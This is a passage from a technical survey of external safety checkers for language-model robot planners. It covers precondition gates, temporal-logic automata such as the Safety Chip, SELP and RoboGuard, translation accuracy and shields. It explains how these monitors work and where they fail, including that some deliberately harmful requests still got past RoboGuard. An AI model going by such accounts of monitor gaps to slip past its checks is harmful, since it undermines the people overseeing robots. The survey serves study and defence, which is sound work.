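| Share of actions that satisfied the true preconditions | Smaller model | Larger model |
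|---|---|---|
| No preconditions given | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Preconditions in the prompt | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Preconditions in the prompt and enforced | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Telling the models the rules made almost no difference, while enforcing them removed more than half of the violations. The models were small by present standards, and with ten examples the larger one complied 97% of the time without any rules. In a text-based household game, enforcement raised the best planner's share of compliant actions from 81% to 96%, but the planner's task success rate rose only from 44% to 48%.

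If the software runs out of attempts without finding a compliant action, it carries out the model's first choice anyway. The checker in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* instead rejects the plan after a set number of failed repairs.

Learning only from successes also makes rules too strict. In the restaurant dialogues, the system should answer a question whenever the user has asked it. In all the recordings, a database search had also succeeded before the system answered, so the learned rule required that too. The rule permitted an answer in only 57% of the situations in which one was allowed.

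### Robot programs in 2026

Planners still write robot programs, and newer systems place the checks in different parts of the software. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) has a coding agent develop a program through trials on a task and then freezes the program. In tests on eight real-world tasks, the program's decision rules stayed fixed while live sensor readings supplied the values. This partly answers the objection about newly invented assertions, because engineers can read and test a frozen program before the robot relies on it.

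*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) also uses coding agents, which write tools for the robot. A second agent chooses a tool, and shared software outside the generated code checks each motion before carrying it out. The second agent then sees the result before choosing again.

The quality of the programs varies widely. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents wrote and revised programs for 25 simulated tasks, using camera images and feedback but not the simulator's internal record. Success rates for the nine agent setups ranged from 2.7% to 73.3%. *CaP-X* (2026) notes that earlier systems often relied on high-level functions designed by people, which makes it hard to tell how much the model contributed to their success. A function such as "pick up this object" may contain many checks that the model did not have to write. In *CaP-X*'s tests, execution feedback and repeated attempts made programs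 built from simpler functions considerably more reliable.

### Re-prompting from precondition errors

Raman, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *CAPE*, had already moved the checks out of the planner, expanding a workshop paper from the same year. Their system stores preconditions with the robot's skills, so an engineer writes them once per skill instead of a model writing them for every plan. It builds a plan one step at a time:

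1. The planning model writes the next step in ordinary English.
2. A second language model finds the skill whose description is closest in meaning.
3. The software compares the skill's preconditions with the current state of the environment.
4. If they all hold, the step joins the plan. Otherwise the software adds an error message to the prompt and asks for a corrective step.

The planning model never receives the preconditions or the state. When it gets a message that the robot has no free hand, for example, it has to infer that the robot should first put something down.

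Raman and colleagues varied how much information the error message contained. The shortest version was "Task Failed", and the second included the failed action and its object. The third also included the violated precondition, and the fourth added three examples of errors with suitable corrections. They tested the versions on 100 household tasks in each of seven VirtualHome scenes, and on six tasks in each of two rooms with a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot with one arm. People then judged whether a sample of the plans achieved the task.

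| Method | VirtualHome: plans fully executable | VirtualHome: judged correct | Spot: plans fully executable | Spot: judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 73% | 38% | 42% | 17% |
| Try the next-best action | 76% | 39% | 75% | 13% |
| SayCan with perfect affordance values | 100% | 29% | 83% | 28% |
| "Task Failed" | 98% | 41% | 75% | 18% |
| Names the failed action | 98% | 42% | 75% | 20% |
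| Gives the violated precondition | 98% | 43% | 100% | 32% |
| Also gives three examples | 99% | 47% | 100% | 45% |

In VirtualHome, the two-word message was enough to make nearly every plan executable. Trying the model's next-best actions in turn was far less effective, so extra attempts alone do not explain the gain. After a failure message, the model seems to propose a different kind of action, such as one that removes the obstacle. On Spot, which had only 14 skills, the reason for the failure mattered more. When the task was to prepare for a run, the messages led the planner to make Spot stand up before walking and to work around having only one arm.

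Another version, which matched steps to skills differently, reached 50% correct in both settings. The paper reports this as a 76% improvement over SayCan on the robot, a relative figure for the rise from 28% to 50%. The Spot percentages are rough because there were only 12 task-and-room combinations and the judges agreed with each other little more than chance would predict.

With perfect affordance values, SayCan never chose an impossible action in VirtualHome, yet fewer of its plans were correct than those generated with no feedback at all. Raman and colleagues think that only filtering out impossible actions can hide the problem from the planner. If the next sensible action is impossible, SayCan takes the most likely possible action, which may not be the one needed to make the blocked action possible. An error message would at least give the planner the information that the action is blocked.

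Even at best, only half of the plans were correct, although almost all were executable. Precondition checks can't detect a plan whose steps all work but which does the wrong thing. The tests also favored the checker by assuming that every skill works perfectly and that engineers have written all the preconditions.

### Preconditions drafted by a model

A language model can also suggest preconditions that engineers missed. *Robot Task Planning and Situation Handling in Open Worlds* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) combines GPT-3 with a conventional planner that searches over written preconditions and effects. Before each action, the software queries GPT-3 on whether the action is suitable in the current situation, for example whether a robot should pour water into a broken cup. If the answer is no, the software adds a new precondition and the planner makes a new plan. If no plan exists with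 the added precondition, the software queries GPT-3 about new effects, such as whether a chopping board can hold a steak.

In a reversal of ProgPrompt's arrangement, the language model supplies common sense and a separate program applies it. Once a new rule is in the planner, it applies to every later plan. Ding and colleagues collected 561 descriptions of things that could go wrong in a home, such as a tap with no water, and used them in simulation. Their system succeeded more often than three alternatives on all six household tasks. But a bad suggestion enters the rules as easily as a good one. GPT-3 also proposed drinking water from a pan, which is possible but not what most people want.

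*ConceptAgent* (Rivera, Byrd and colleagues, 2024) had a model draft the preconditions for each of the robot's actions once, before the task begins. The prompt supplies 17 basic predicates, such as whether an object is visible or can be opened, and ways to combine them, including an if-then condition. In the worked example, searching a piece of furniture requires that the robot's hand be empty and that the furniture be open if it can be opened. The robot can therefore search a countertop, which cannot be opened.

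During the task, ordinary code evaluates the drafted preconditions. If $P$ is the set for the chosen action and $s$ is the current state, the code computes

$$U = \{\,p \in P : p \text{ is false in } s\,\}.$$

If $U$ is empty, the robot acts. Otherwise the software blocks the action and gives the planner the list $U$. In one run in a simulated kitchen, the robot reached a closed drawer while holding a credit card. It put the card down by the sink, opened the drawer, went back for the card and put it in the drawer, a detour the salmon program could not have produced.

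An expert had written 42 preconditions for the same ten actions. The model drafted 38, of which 37 matched the expert's. That leaves five missing, although the paper reports six. Rivera and colleagues argue that a missing precondition does no harm compared with having no checker, and that only a wrong one can make planning worse. This is right for task success, but a missing precondition can still let the checker pass an action it should block, and people may supervise a robot less closely if they think a checker is protecting it.

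On 40 harder tasks in simulation, a basic planner using Llama 3.1 70B completed two without the precondition checks and five with them. A search that compared several possible sequences of actions gave no improvement on its own, but the search and the checks together completed ten. The numbers are small, but the checks seem to matter more when the planner has alternatives to choose from. Only six of 30 trials with a real Spot robot succeeded, even though the plans were highly accurate in every trial. The robot failed at finding, recognising, grasping and placing objects.

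### SAGE: a checker in 250 lines

*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) removes the language model from the check. Its checker is about 250 lines of handwritten Python, based on the list of actions in AI2-THOR, a household simulator. On a small onboard computer, the checker takes a median of 0.008 milliseconds per plan, while the language model takes several seconds.

The checker describes the world with five fields:

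- `arrived`: where the robot is
- `found`: what it has located
- `holding`: what is in its hand
- `opened`: which containers are open
- `on`: which appliances are switched on

Each action has a rule that checks these fields. To pick something up, the robot must have found an object and be holding nothing. To place an object, it must be holding one and have arrived at the right location. It can open or switch on only the object it has found, and put things only into a container listed as open.

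The checker simulates the plan one action at a time, updating the fields with each action's effects before it tests the next action. It stops at the first violation and reports the step and the type of error.

| Proposed action | Condition | Result | Change to the fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the salmon | None listed | Pass | `found` = salmon |
| Pick up the salmon | Something found, nothing held | Pass | `holding` = salmon |
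| Move to the microwave | None listed | Pass | `arrived` = microwave |
| Put it in the microwave | Microwave listed in `opened` | Fail | Simulation stops |

The planner receives the error and rewrites that part of the plan. SAGE divides each task into sub-goals, so it can leave the other parts unchanged. When Bui and colleagues made an action fail partway through a task, SAGE needed an average of 1.18 calls to the language model to recover. Planners that rewrote the whole remaining plan needed between 2.87 and 3.71, and all of them recovered every time.

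The printed rule for picking up an object requires only that the robot has found something, not necessarily the object it is about to pick up. A larger weakness is that the fields start empty and the checker fills them in from the plan itself. If the microwave is already open, the checker will still block the salmon step until the plan includes opening the door. If the plan says to find a cup, the checker records the cup as found, whether or not there is one.

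Bui and colleagues found that, on tasks with several goals, about 53% of the steps in SAGE's plans named an object that was not visible, almost the same as the 55% for the strongest alternative. Some of those objects may have been in a cupboard, but Bui and colleagues also list references to absent objects as a remaining weakness. In a separate test, 96% of SAGE's steps satisfied the written preconditions but the simulator accepted only 71%, so most of the steps it rejected had met every written precondition.

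### What the gate improved

Bui and colleagues tested the checker as a gate by adding it to four kinds of planner, using four language models and 38 tasks. When the gate found a violation, the software repaired that part of the plan before the action ran. They measured success by the share of steps that the simulator accepted. The checker has no access to the simulator's results, so a plan doesn't score higher just because it passes the check.

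The gate stopped 206 actions in all. It has fewer actions to stop when a planner makes fewer precondition errors. For a planner that wrote its whole plan in one go, the gate raised the share of accepted steps by 0.107, a statistically significant gain. The gain was 0.081 for a planner that reasoned step by step first, 0.041 for one that divided the task into sub-goals, and 0.016 for SAGE itself, which already checks its plans while writing them. These last three gains were not significant.

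A test on an outside benchmark, VirtualHome, supports the same conclusion. Over 305 tasks, the checker raised the share of executable plans by about 3.6 points for the two smaller models but lowered it by 1.5 points for the largest. It removed unnecessary steps for every model, but the share of plans that achieved their goal did not change. Raman and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern, with executability improving much more than correctness.

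All the models in the study had between 3 and 32 billion parameters, small enough to run on a local computer. The strongest models available in late 2026 probably make fewer precondition errors, so the gate may help them less. But the gate takes almost no computation, and a robot that has to plan without an internet connection will often use a small model.

### Rules from logs, and what they leave out

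Someone has to write 250 lines of rules for each new set of actions, or a program has to learn them. Bui and colleagues' software learned them from records of attempted actions, each with the state beforehand and whether the attempt succeeded, by looking for the combination of conditions that each action needed. It recovered 14 of the 16 handwritten rules from the original simulated homes and 13 of 16 from new, computer-generated ones. In ALFWorld, the text-based household game that Logeswaran and colleagues also used, the learned rules scored 0.89 on data not used for learning.

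Records of failures give this method an advantage over learning from demonstrations alone. If an action succeeds with the door closed, an open door can't be a precondition, and if it fails whenever the door is closed, an open door probably is one. But the learned rules can refer only to the fields the engineers chose to record, so no amount of data about the five fields would reveal that a shelf was too weak for a heavy pot.

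Bui and colleagues tested SAGE only in simulation. They found that the automatic tests of task success were unreliable, with one accepting just 8% of the reference plans, so they had two people, one of them an author, judge 72 results without knowing which planner had produced them. SAGE succeeded in 53% of cases, compared with 40% for the one-shot planner and 28% for the planner that used sub-goals without SAGE's checks.

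The paper describes the 206 blocked actions as unsafe, but its printed rules test only feasibility and would let the robot put a phone in a full sink. *SafeInferCom* (2026) calls an outside checker while the language model is still writing its plan. In its standard tests, too, "unsafe" mostly means that an action's preconditions did not hold. Its guarantee covers only the rules and starting facts that the checker receives, not perception errors or rules that nobody wrote. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes the same limit for plan checkers in general.

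SAGE's printed rules also check only one moment at a time. The `on` field can record that the stove is lit, but no listed rule requires the robot to turn it off before leaving the kitchen.

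## Rules about order and time, checked by an automaton, from 2023

A precondition could let the robot leave the kitchen only if the stove is off. Other household rules depend on what happened earlier or on what must happen later, and a test of the present state can't enforce them. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) give the example "don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" in *Plug in the Safety Chip*.

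The natural precondition for picking up the pie is `in(fish, fridge)`, which works only while the fish stays in the fridge. Suppose the robot put the fish there this morning and has just taken it out for cooking. The robot has obeyed the rule, because the fish went in first, but the precondition is false and the checker blocks the pickup. Without the precondition, the checker would allow the pickup even if the fish had never left the counter. In both cases the fish is on the counter and the gripper is empty, so a checker that reads only the present state can't tell the two cases apart.

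The missing information is whether the fish has ever been in the fridge. An engineer could add a field for this by hand, and another for every similar rule. Yang and colleagues instead connected a language-model planner to an older method that tracks such information automatically. Someone writes the rule in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a formal language for order and time, and standard software converts it into an *automaton*, which stores only the information about past events needed to apply the rule.

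### Always, eventually, until and weak until

An LTL formula is true or false of a whole sequence of states. Time advances in steps, and every predicate is true or false at each step.

| Operator | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Always | $\Box\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step |
| Eventually | $\Diamond\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step |
| Until | $\varphi\,\mathcal{U}\,\psi$ | $\psi$ holds now or later, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that |
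| Weak until | $\varphi\,\mathcal{W}\,\psi$ | As for "until", except that $\psi$ may never hold, in which case $\varphi$ must hold forever |

The symbols ¬, ∧, ∨ and → mean "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". If $p$ means that the robot is holding the pie and $f$ means that the fish is in the fridge, the rule is

$$\neg p\;\mathcal{W}\;f.$$

The robot may not hold the pie until the fish is in the fridge, and if the fish never goes in, the robot may never hold the pie. The ordinary "until" adds a duty:

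$$\varphi\,\mathcal{U}\,\psi \;\equiv\; (\varphi\,\mathcal{W}\,\psi)\wedge\Diamond\psi.$$

With $\mathcal{U}$, the fish must also reach the fridge at some point, so a robot that only had to water the plants would break the rule if it finished with the fish still on the counter. The English word "before" is ambiguous on this point. Yang and colleagues use $\mathcal{U}$ in their illustration of the pie rule and $\mathcal{W}$ in the ordering rules of a longer worked example.

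### The pie rule as an automaton

The automaton follows from an identity that splits the rule into a condition on the present and a condition on the rest of the sequence:

$$\neg p\,\mathcal{W}\,f \;\equiv\; f \,\vee\, \bigl(\neg p \wedge \bigcirc(\neg p\,\mathcal{W}\,f)\bigr),$$

where $\bigcirc$ means "at the next step". If the fish is in the fridge, nothing remains to check. If it isn't, and the robot isn't holding the pie, the same rule applies again at the next step. If the fish isn't in the fridge and the robot is holding the pie, the robot has broken the rule. The automaton therefore needs three memory states, here called Waiting, Free and Broken.

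| Memory state | Fish in fridge | Fish not in fridge, pie not held | Fish not in fridge, pie held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Free | Waiting | Broken |
| Free | Free | Free | Free |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

In the following two runs, the fish and the pie start on the counter, the fridge is open, and the robot has one gripper.

| Step | Good sequence | Memory state | Bad sequence | Memory state |
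|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Waiting | | Waiting |
| 1 | Pick up the fish | Waiting | Pick up the fish | Waiting |
| 2 | Put it in the fridge | Free | Put it back on the counter | Waiting |
| 3 | Pick it up again | Free | Pick up the pie | Broken |
| 4 | Put it on the counter | Free | | |
| 5 | Pick up the pie | Free | | |

Just before the robot reaches for the pie, the scene is identical in both runs, but the memory state is Free in one and Waiting in the other. The checker can also catch a violation before it happens, by working out the truth values that an action should produce and looking up which state they would lead to. Picking up the pie in the bad sequence would lead to Broken, so the checker blocks it.

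The software can combine several rules into one automaton by joining their formulas with "and". These automata can become large. In a set of drone tasks with up to five ordering rules each, they averaged 354 memory states and about 21,000 transitions (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025, *SELP*).

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses *formula progression* instead of building an automaton. After each step, the software rewrites every formula into what the rest of the sequence still has to satisfy. The pie rule either stays the same or becomes "true" or "false". Because the rules stay separate, an engineer can add or remove one while the system is running, and the software can report which rule an action broke.

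### Safety and liveness

Alamdari and colleagues describe software that gives each rule one of three verdicts at every step. A rule is "satisfied" if no later steps could break it, "violated" if no later steps could make it hold, and undecided otherwise.

The pie rule with $\mathcal{W}$ is a *safety* rule in the logicians' sense, which means that any violation shows at a definite moment. This meaning is narrower than the everyday one, since the rule has little to do with danger. A *liveness* rule requires something to happen later. For example, Yang and colleagues tested the rule that a robot which opens the fridge must close it later:

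$$\Box\bigl(\text{open} \rightarrow \Diamond\neg\text{open}\bigr).$$

If a robot must eventually close the fridge, it could still do so tomorrow even after leaving it open for a day, so the monitor's verdict stays undecided. A deadline turns such a duty into a safety rule, which the robot breaks if it misses the deadline. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) includes a rule that a mine rover must leave a blast zone within 60 seconds.

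This difference limits what a monitor can enforce. Basin and colleagues (2012) summarize Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) as showing that a mechanism that monitors a system as it runs can enforce only safety properties. Schneider's monitor can stop the system but can't act for it, so it can't ensure that a robot closes an open fridge. If the monitor lets the robot continue, the robot may never close the door, and if it halts the robot, the door stays open.

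A monitor that can insert actions can enforce some further rules, for instance by closing the fridge door itself. Yang and colleagues rely on the fact that household tasks end. Their planner must write "DONE" when it finishes, and the checker treats this as one more action. If any duty is outstanding, the checker blocks "DONE" and the planner has to continue. However, a robot whose battery runs out before then can still leave the fridge open.

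### The Safety Chip

The Safety Chip is an add-on for an existing planner. Yang and colleagues built it around GPT-4, and it works in six steps:

1. An expert in LTL writes each rule in English.
2. GPT-4 picks out the phrases that refer to objects and places. Software matches each phrase to the closest entry in a fixed vocabulary, and GPT-4 translates the sentence with letters in place of the names.
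3. The expert checks the resulting formulas.
4. Software joins the formulas and converts them into an automaton.
5. Before each action, the software predicts the resulting truth values and advances the automaton. If the rules could then no longer all be satisfied, it removes the action from the plan.
6. GPT-4 receives the rules, the recent changes in truth values and the blocked action, and writes an explanation. The software adds this to the planner's prompt and requests another action.

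The third step relies on earlier evidence that even experts find it easier to check a formula than to write one. Yang and colleagues based the sixth step, re-prompting, partly on an early version of CAPE. GPT-4 explains violations but doesn't decide whether one has occurred, because they consider language models too unreliable for that.

In one run, a Spot robot had to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten rules. The planner first tried to send it to the bedside table, where the book was, but the checker blocked the action because one rule required a visit to the bookshelf first. The planner then sent the robot to the bookshelf and on to the bedside table. On the way, the robot passed the lamp and went through the hallway, which triggered rules requiring it to visit the television and a statue later. The plan did not mention the lamp or the hallway, but the Safety Chip also tracks predicates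 between the start and end of an action. Next, the checker blocked "grab book" because the coffee machine had to be on first.

After shelving the book, the planner wrote "DONE" too early, and the checker blocked it. GPT-4's explanation listed two remaining duties: visiting the television and moving some mail to the office table. The planner did both and wrote "DONE" again, but the checker blocked it again because the robot had not visited the statue. That duty had applied since the robot's first trip through the hallway, but GPT-4 had left it out of the first explanation. The automaton still detected the missed visit, but the omission led to another round of planning.

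### Results in simulation and on a robot

Yang and colleagues tested the system on 20 household tasks in VirtualHome, with one to five rules per task. One set of tests had rules only about the order of visiting rooms, and the other also had rules about handling objects. A run counted as safe if the robot never broke a rule, and as successful if it reached the goal.

| Planner | Rooms: success | Rooms: safe | Handling objects: success | Handling objects: safe |
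|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Rules in the prompt, reworded by experts | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Safety Chip, unverified formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, verified formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

In tasks where the robot handled objects, putting the rules in the prompt raised the safety rate from 30% to 56%. Wording the rules more precisely added only six points, so vague English was not the main problem. The Safety Chip reached 94% with unverified formulas and 100% with verified ones. Mistranslations in the unverified formulas also blocked actions that the tasks needed, so that version completed fewer tasks. Success rates were high overall partly because planning was easy, since each prompt included the correct sequence of actions for a reworded version of the same goal.

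Yang and colleagues tested the Spot robot on two tasks with up to ten rules each. The safety rate was 34% for a planner given the rules in its prompt, 55% for Code as Policies, the program-writing method from 2022, and 100% for the Safety Chip. With more than five rules, the rate fell to 0% for the prompted planner and 40% for Code as Policies. The test was small, with two runs of each task, and Code as Policies received no feedback about broken rules. In three further tests where the rules contradicted the task, the Safety Chip ended the task without breaking a rule, while the other two planners continued and broke rules.

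All of these figures come from a version of GPT-4 released in June 2023, and current models would probably follow more of the rules given in the prompt.

### What the 100% rests on

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the 100% depends on two assumptions. The truth values must be correct, so that the checker knows, for example, whether the fish is in the fridge. The *transition model*, which predicts how each action changes those values, must also be correct. In VirtualHome, the software read the truth values from the simulator. On the Spot robot, the researchers assumed no mechanical failures and no mistranslations.

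The test also measured safety with the same automaton that enforced it, so a correctly programmed checker with verified formulas and perfect information had to score 100%. The more informative results are that the checker barely reduced the number of completed tasks and that unverified formulas lowered the safety rate to 94% or 84%.

An error in the state estimate can also do more harm here than in an ordinary precondition check. Suppose the fish slips out of the gripper beside the fridge, but the transition model records it as inside. The automaton moves from Waiting to Free and never moves back, so the robot can still take the pie even though a camera may correct the fish's position a second later. A precondition would block the pie again once the estimate was corrected. A single false reading that the robot is holding the pie would likewise leave the automaton in Broken permanently. Alamdari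 and colleagues offer a variant that resets the rule after each violation, partly because of such noisy readings.

### Why software applies the rule

A language model, instead of an automaton, could judge whether a plan follows the formulas. *SafePlan* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2025) takes roughly this approach. A language model writes conditions in the style of LTL, then reasons in text about whether the robot's plan or program meets them, without full *model checking* (an exhaustive search for violations).

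Alamdari and colleagues tested how well language models detect violations of rules about order and time. They collected logs of AI agents delivering packages by truck, cooking in a text game and carrying out simulated science experiments. In one method, a language model read the whole log and looked for broken rules. In the other, a language model only determined which predicates were true at each step, and software applied the LTL formulas. The second method found violations more accurately, and with it even small models matched or beat the largest models working alone. The language models' own judgements were less accurate when related events were further apart and when there were more rules and predicates.

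These were text environments, where labelling each step is easier than from a robot's camera. Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor's verdicts are correct only if the labels are perfect, a condition Yang and colleagues also need.

### SELP: voting on the formula and masking the plan

SELP, a system by Wu and colleagues, addresses two weak points in the Safety Chip, its translations and its slow cycle of blocking and re-prompting. A language model restates the user's instruction in 20 ways and generates ten formulas from each restatement. Software then groups the 200 formulas by logical equivalence and takes one from the largest group.

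For example, "If you visit A, then in the next step you should visit B" could produce two different formulas:

$$\Box(A \rightarrow \bigcirc B) \wedge \Box(A \rightarrow \Diamond\neg A) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Diamond(A \wedge \Diamond B).$$

The first formula requires the robot to visit B immediately after every visit to A, and also requires it to leave A. The second requires the robot to visit A and then B at some later time, so it captures neither "if" nor "next". In the paper's example, most restatements lead to the first formula, which is therefore selected.

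Voting raised the share of correct translations from 88.4% to 98.0% for the drone tasks, and from 87.4% to 95.2% for block-sorting tasks with a robot arm. A majority vote can give high confidence if the model is right more than half the time, as Wu and colleagues argue, but only if its errors are independent. If each formula had an independent 88% chance of being right, 200 votes would almost never produce a wrong result. The remaining errors were presumably in sentences that the model misread the same way most of the time, and more votes would not correct those.

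SELP then applies the formula while the planner is still writing, a technique known as *constrained decoding*. Suppose the planner has written "Goto" and gives landmark A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04. The software tries A in the automaton and finds that no continuation could then satisfy the formula. It sets A's probability to zero and divides the others by the remaining 0.25:

$$P(B) = \frac{0.19}{0.25} = 0.76, \qquad P(D) = \frac{0.04}{0.25} = 0.16.$$

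The planner chooses again from these values. Unlike a low affordance value in SayCan, a zero can't be outweighed. However, the planner receives no explanation, and Wu and colleagues list the lack of a feedback mechanism as a limitation. The automaton shows only whether the formula can still be satisfied in principle. To establish that the robot can satisfy it in a particular building, the software also needs a model of that building. Shields use such a model to compute safe actions in advance.

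Wu and colleagues tested each system on 500 problems of each kind. The table shows the share of plans that satisfied the whole specification, including the goal.

| Planner | Drone tasks | Sorting blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B alone | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 37.6% | 30.8% |
| Safety Chip with GPT-4 | 84.4% | 73.2% |
| SELP without training on plans | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| SELP without constrained decoding | 80.8% | 69.6% |
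| Full SELP | 95.2% | 93.6% |

The full version of SELP uses a Llama model trained on tens of thousands of example plans, so its lead over the Safety Chip is not due to masking alone. Without that training, SELP did better than the Safety Chip on one set of tasks and worse on the other. But its planner was a much weaker model than GPT-4 and rarely produced a correct plan unaided, so constrained decoding seems able to make up for much of a weak planner's difficulty with rules. SELP was also faster, taking about 6 seconds to plan a drone task compared with 28 for the Safety Chip.

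None of the systems reached 100%, although both SELP and the Safety Chip enforce their formulas exactly. Some formulas were wrong, and Wu and colleagues also counted a run as a failure if it exceeded its limit on time or number of prompts. A brute-force search through the automaton for a valid plan succeeded on only 84.6% of drone tasks within five minutes.

### RoboGuard: general rules fitted to the scene

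The Safety Chip requires someone to name the objects and places in each rule beforehand, which an engineer can't do for a robot that enters unfamiliar buildings. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) presents RoboGuard, which starts from general rules such as "do not physically harm anyone" and "stay away from hazardous areas" and interprets them for the robot's current surroundings.

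The robot keeps a map in the form of a graph. Some nodes are regions it can drive through and others are objects or people, with links showing which regions connect and where each object is. A second language model, separate from the planner, receives the general rules, a list of the robot's functions and the current map. It considers each rule in turn and writes LTL formulas whose predicates combine a function with a place or object on the map. If the map shows a construction site in region 4, for example, the second rule might become

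$$\Box\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{region}_4).$$

The second model doesn't receive the user's request, so the wording of the request can't influence the rules. It writes new formulas as the map changes. In one run with a wheeled robot, the map contained no people at first and RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the robot found a person and added them to the map, the second model wrote a rule against driving towards them.

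The next stage is *control synthesis*, computing a plan that is guaranteed to satisfy a formula. The software translates the planner's proposal into LTL and runs it through the automaton for the safety formulas. If the automaton accepts the proposal, the robot carries it out. If the proposal conflicts with the safety formulas, the software produces a plan that satisfies them and follows the user's wishes as far as possible. The Safety Chip would instead send the conflict back to the planner.

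RoboGuard again guarantees only that the plan satisfies the formulas, which may not express what the designer meant by "harm" or "hazardous". In tests, 4.3% of deliberately harmful requests still led to harmful behaviour. This rose to 12.8% when the second model wrote its formulas without first reasoning step by step. The enforcement stage was the same both times, so the difference came from worse formulas. RoboGuard also depends on an accurate, up-to-date map.

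In RoboGuard, a model writes the formulas while the robot is moving, so no expert can approve them. RoboGuard therefore omits the verification step that raised the Safety Chip from 94% to 100%, but its rules fit places nobody described in advance.

### How often translations are wrong

A mistranslated rule is hard to notice because the formula usually looks valid. The translator in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced well-formed formulas 93.7% of the time on a difficult test, but only 27.8% of its formulas had the intended meaning. GPT-4o and other general models of its generation got at most 15.4% right.

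Newer models do much better, although the results vary with the kind of sentence. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated random formulas and had programs and language models put them into English. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly translated 67.7% of the sentences back into formulas, and GPT-5.5 62.8%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, for instance with deeper nesting of operators. When the sentences were instructions for a robot moving between colored regions, Opus 4.7 got only 48.4% right.

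Random formulas are often stranger than the rules people would give a robot, and some of the errors were in the English paraphrases. Bayat and colleagues reviewed sentences that every model had failed on and rewrote 29.3% of all the paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by about ten percentage points.

Schön and colleagues reported figures for newer models on three tests in November 2026. They counted a formula as correct if it was logically equivalent to the intended one.

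| Translator | Robot instructions with new place names | Formula types not seen in training | Commands for a mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Small model on the robot | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |

The sentences in the second test come from Bayat and colleagues and also concern colored regions. The selection and prompts differ, so the rise from 48.4% to 74.0% is only a rough measure of progress.

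For the first and third tests, the small model answers fixed questions, such as whether the robot must never go to a certain place, and an ordinary program assembles the formula from the answers. The formula is always well-formed, and a translation takes about a second on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The program can express only the kinds of rules that the questions cover, so the questions have to cover every kind that people might give.

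Even at the best of these figures, a robot with many rules has a substantial risk of at least one wrong translation. If each translation has a 97.2% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that ten are all correct is $0.972^{10} \approx 0.75$.

One common mistake is to reverse a condition. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that several models often reversed the "if … then" in one requirement, although all of them correctly translated another that the researchers had rated as hard. With this mistake, "if the stove is on, stay in the kitchen" becomes "if you are in the kitchen, the stove must be on". The checker would then let the robot leave with the stove on, but report a violation if the robot stayed and turned it off.

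The prompt that Yang and colleagues used to teach GPT-4 the translation contains a similar error. It pairs "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A" with a formula that forbids picking up A before reaching B. In their illustration of the pie rule, "fridge" in the English sentence is mistranslated as `freezer` in the formula, perhaps because that was the closest entry in the vocabulary.

The same problem occurs outside LTL. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) and concluded that writing the specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for preconditions and effects, had the right meaning. By contrast, Bayat and colleagues' software found a controller for 97.3% of the correct formulas it supported, and every one of those controllers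 satisfied its formula.

Bayat and colleagues therefore have the user check the translation before the robot acts. A program with fixed grammar rules turns the formula back into English, so that $\Box\varphi$ becomes "always $\varphi$ holds", and the user confirms or rejects the sentence. Unlike the Safety Chip, this method doesn't require a person who can read LTL. But the sentences can be awkward, and the user still has to notice the difference between "until" and "weak until". Bayat and colleagues have not yet measured how many errors users catch.

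## Shields computed before the robot moves, from 2015 to 2026

The Safety Chip and SELP block an action only if no later steps could satisfy the rules. That can be too late, because keeping a rule may depend on events outside the robot's control. A *shield* is a monitor computed in advance from the rules and a model of the world. It replaces an action if the robot's surroundings could later force a violation.

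### Why the last step can be too late

Suppose a walking robot must keep its speed at 3 or below on slippery ground. Speeds are whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the robot can slow down by at most 2 per step. The ground may change at any step, and the robot detects it before setting its speed. In symbols,

$$\Box(\text{slippery} \rightarrow \text{speed} \le 3), \qquad \text{speed}_{t+1} \ge \text{speed}_t - 2.$$

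A robot travelling at 10 on dry ground breaks no rule. If the ground turns slippery, the robot can slow only to 8, which is still over the limit for slippery ground. A checker like the Safety Chip would have let it reach 10 because the ground might have stayed dry.

| Speed on dry ground | Lowest speed at the next step | If the ground turns slippery |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Rule kept |
| 5 | 3 | Rule kept |
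| 6 | 4 | Rule broken |
| 10 | 8 | Rule broken |

The robot must therefore never exceed 5 anywhere, although the rule doesn't mention dry ground.

Software can find this limit by treating the problem as a game between the robot and its environment. At each step, the environment sets the ground and then the robot sets its speed. The robot wins if it never breaks the rule. Treating the environment as an opponent covers every sequence of events that the model allows.

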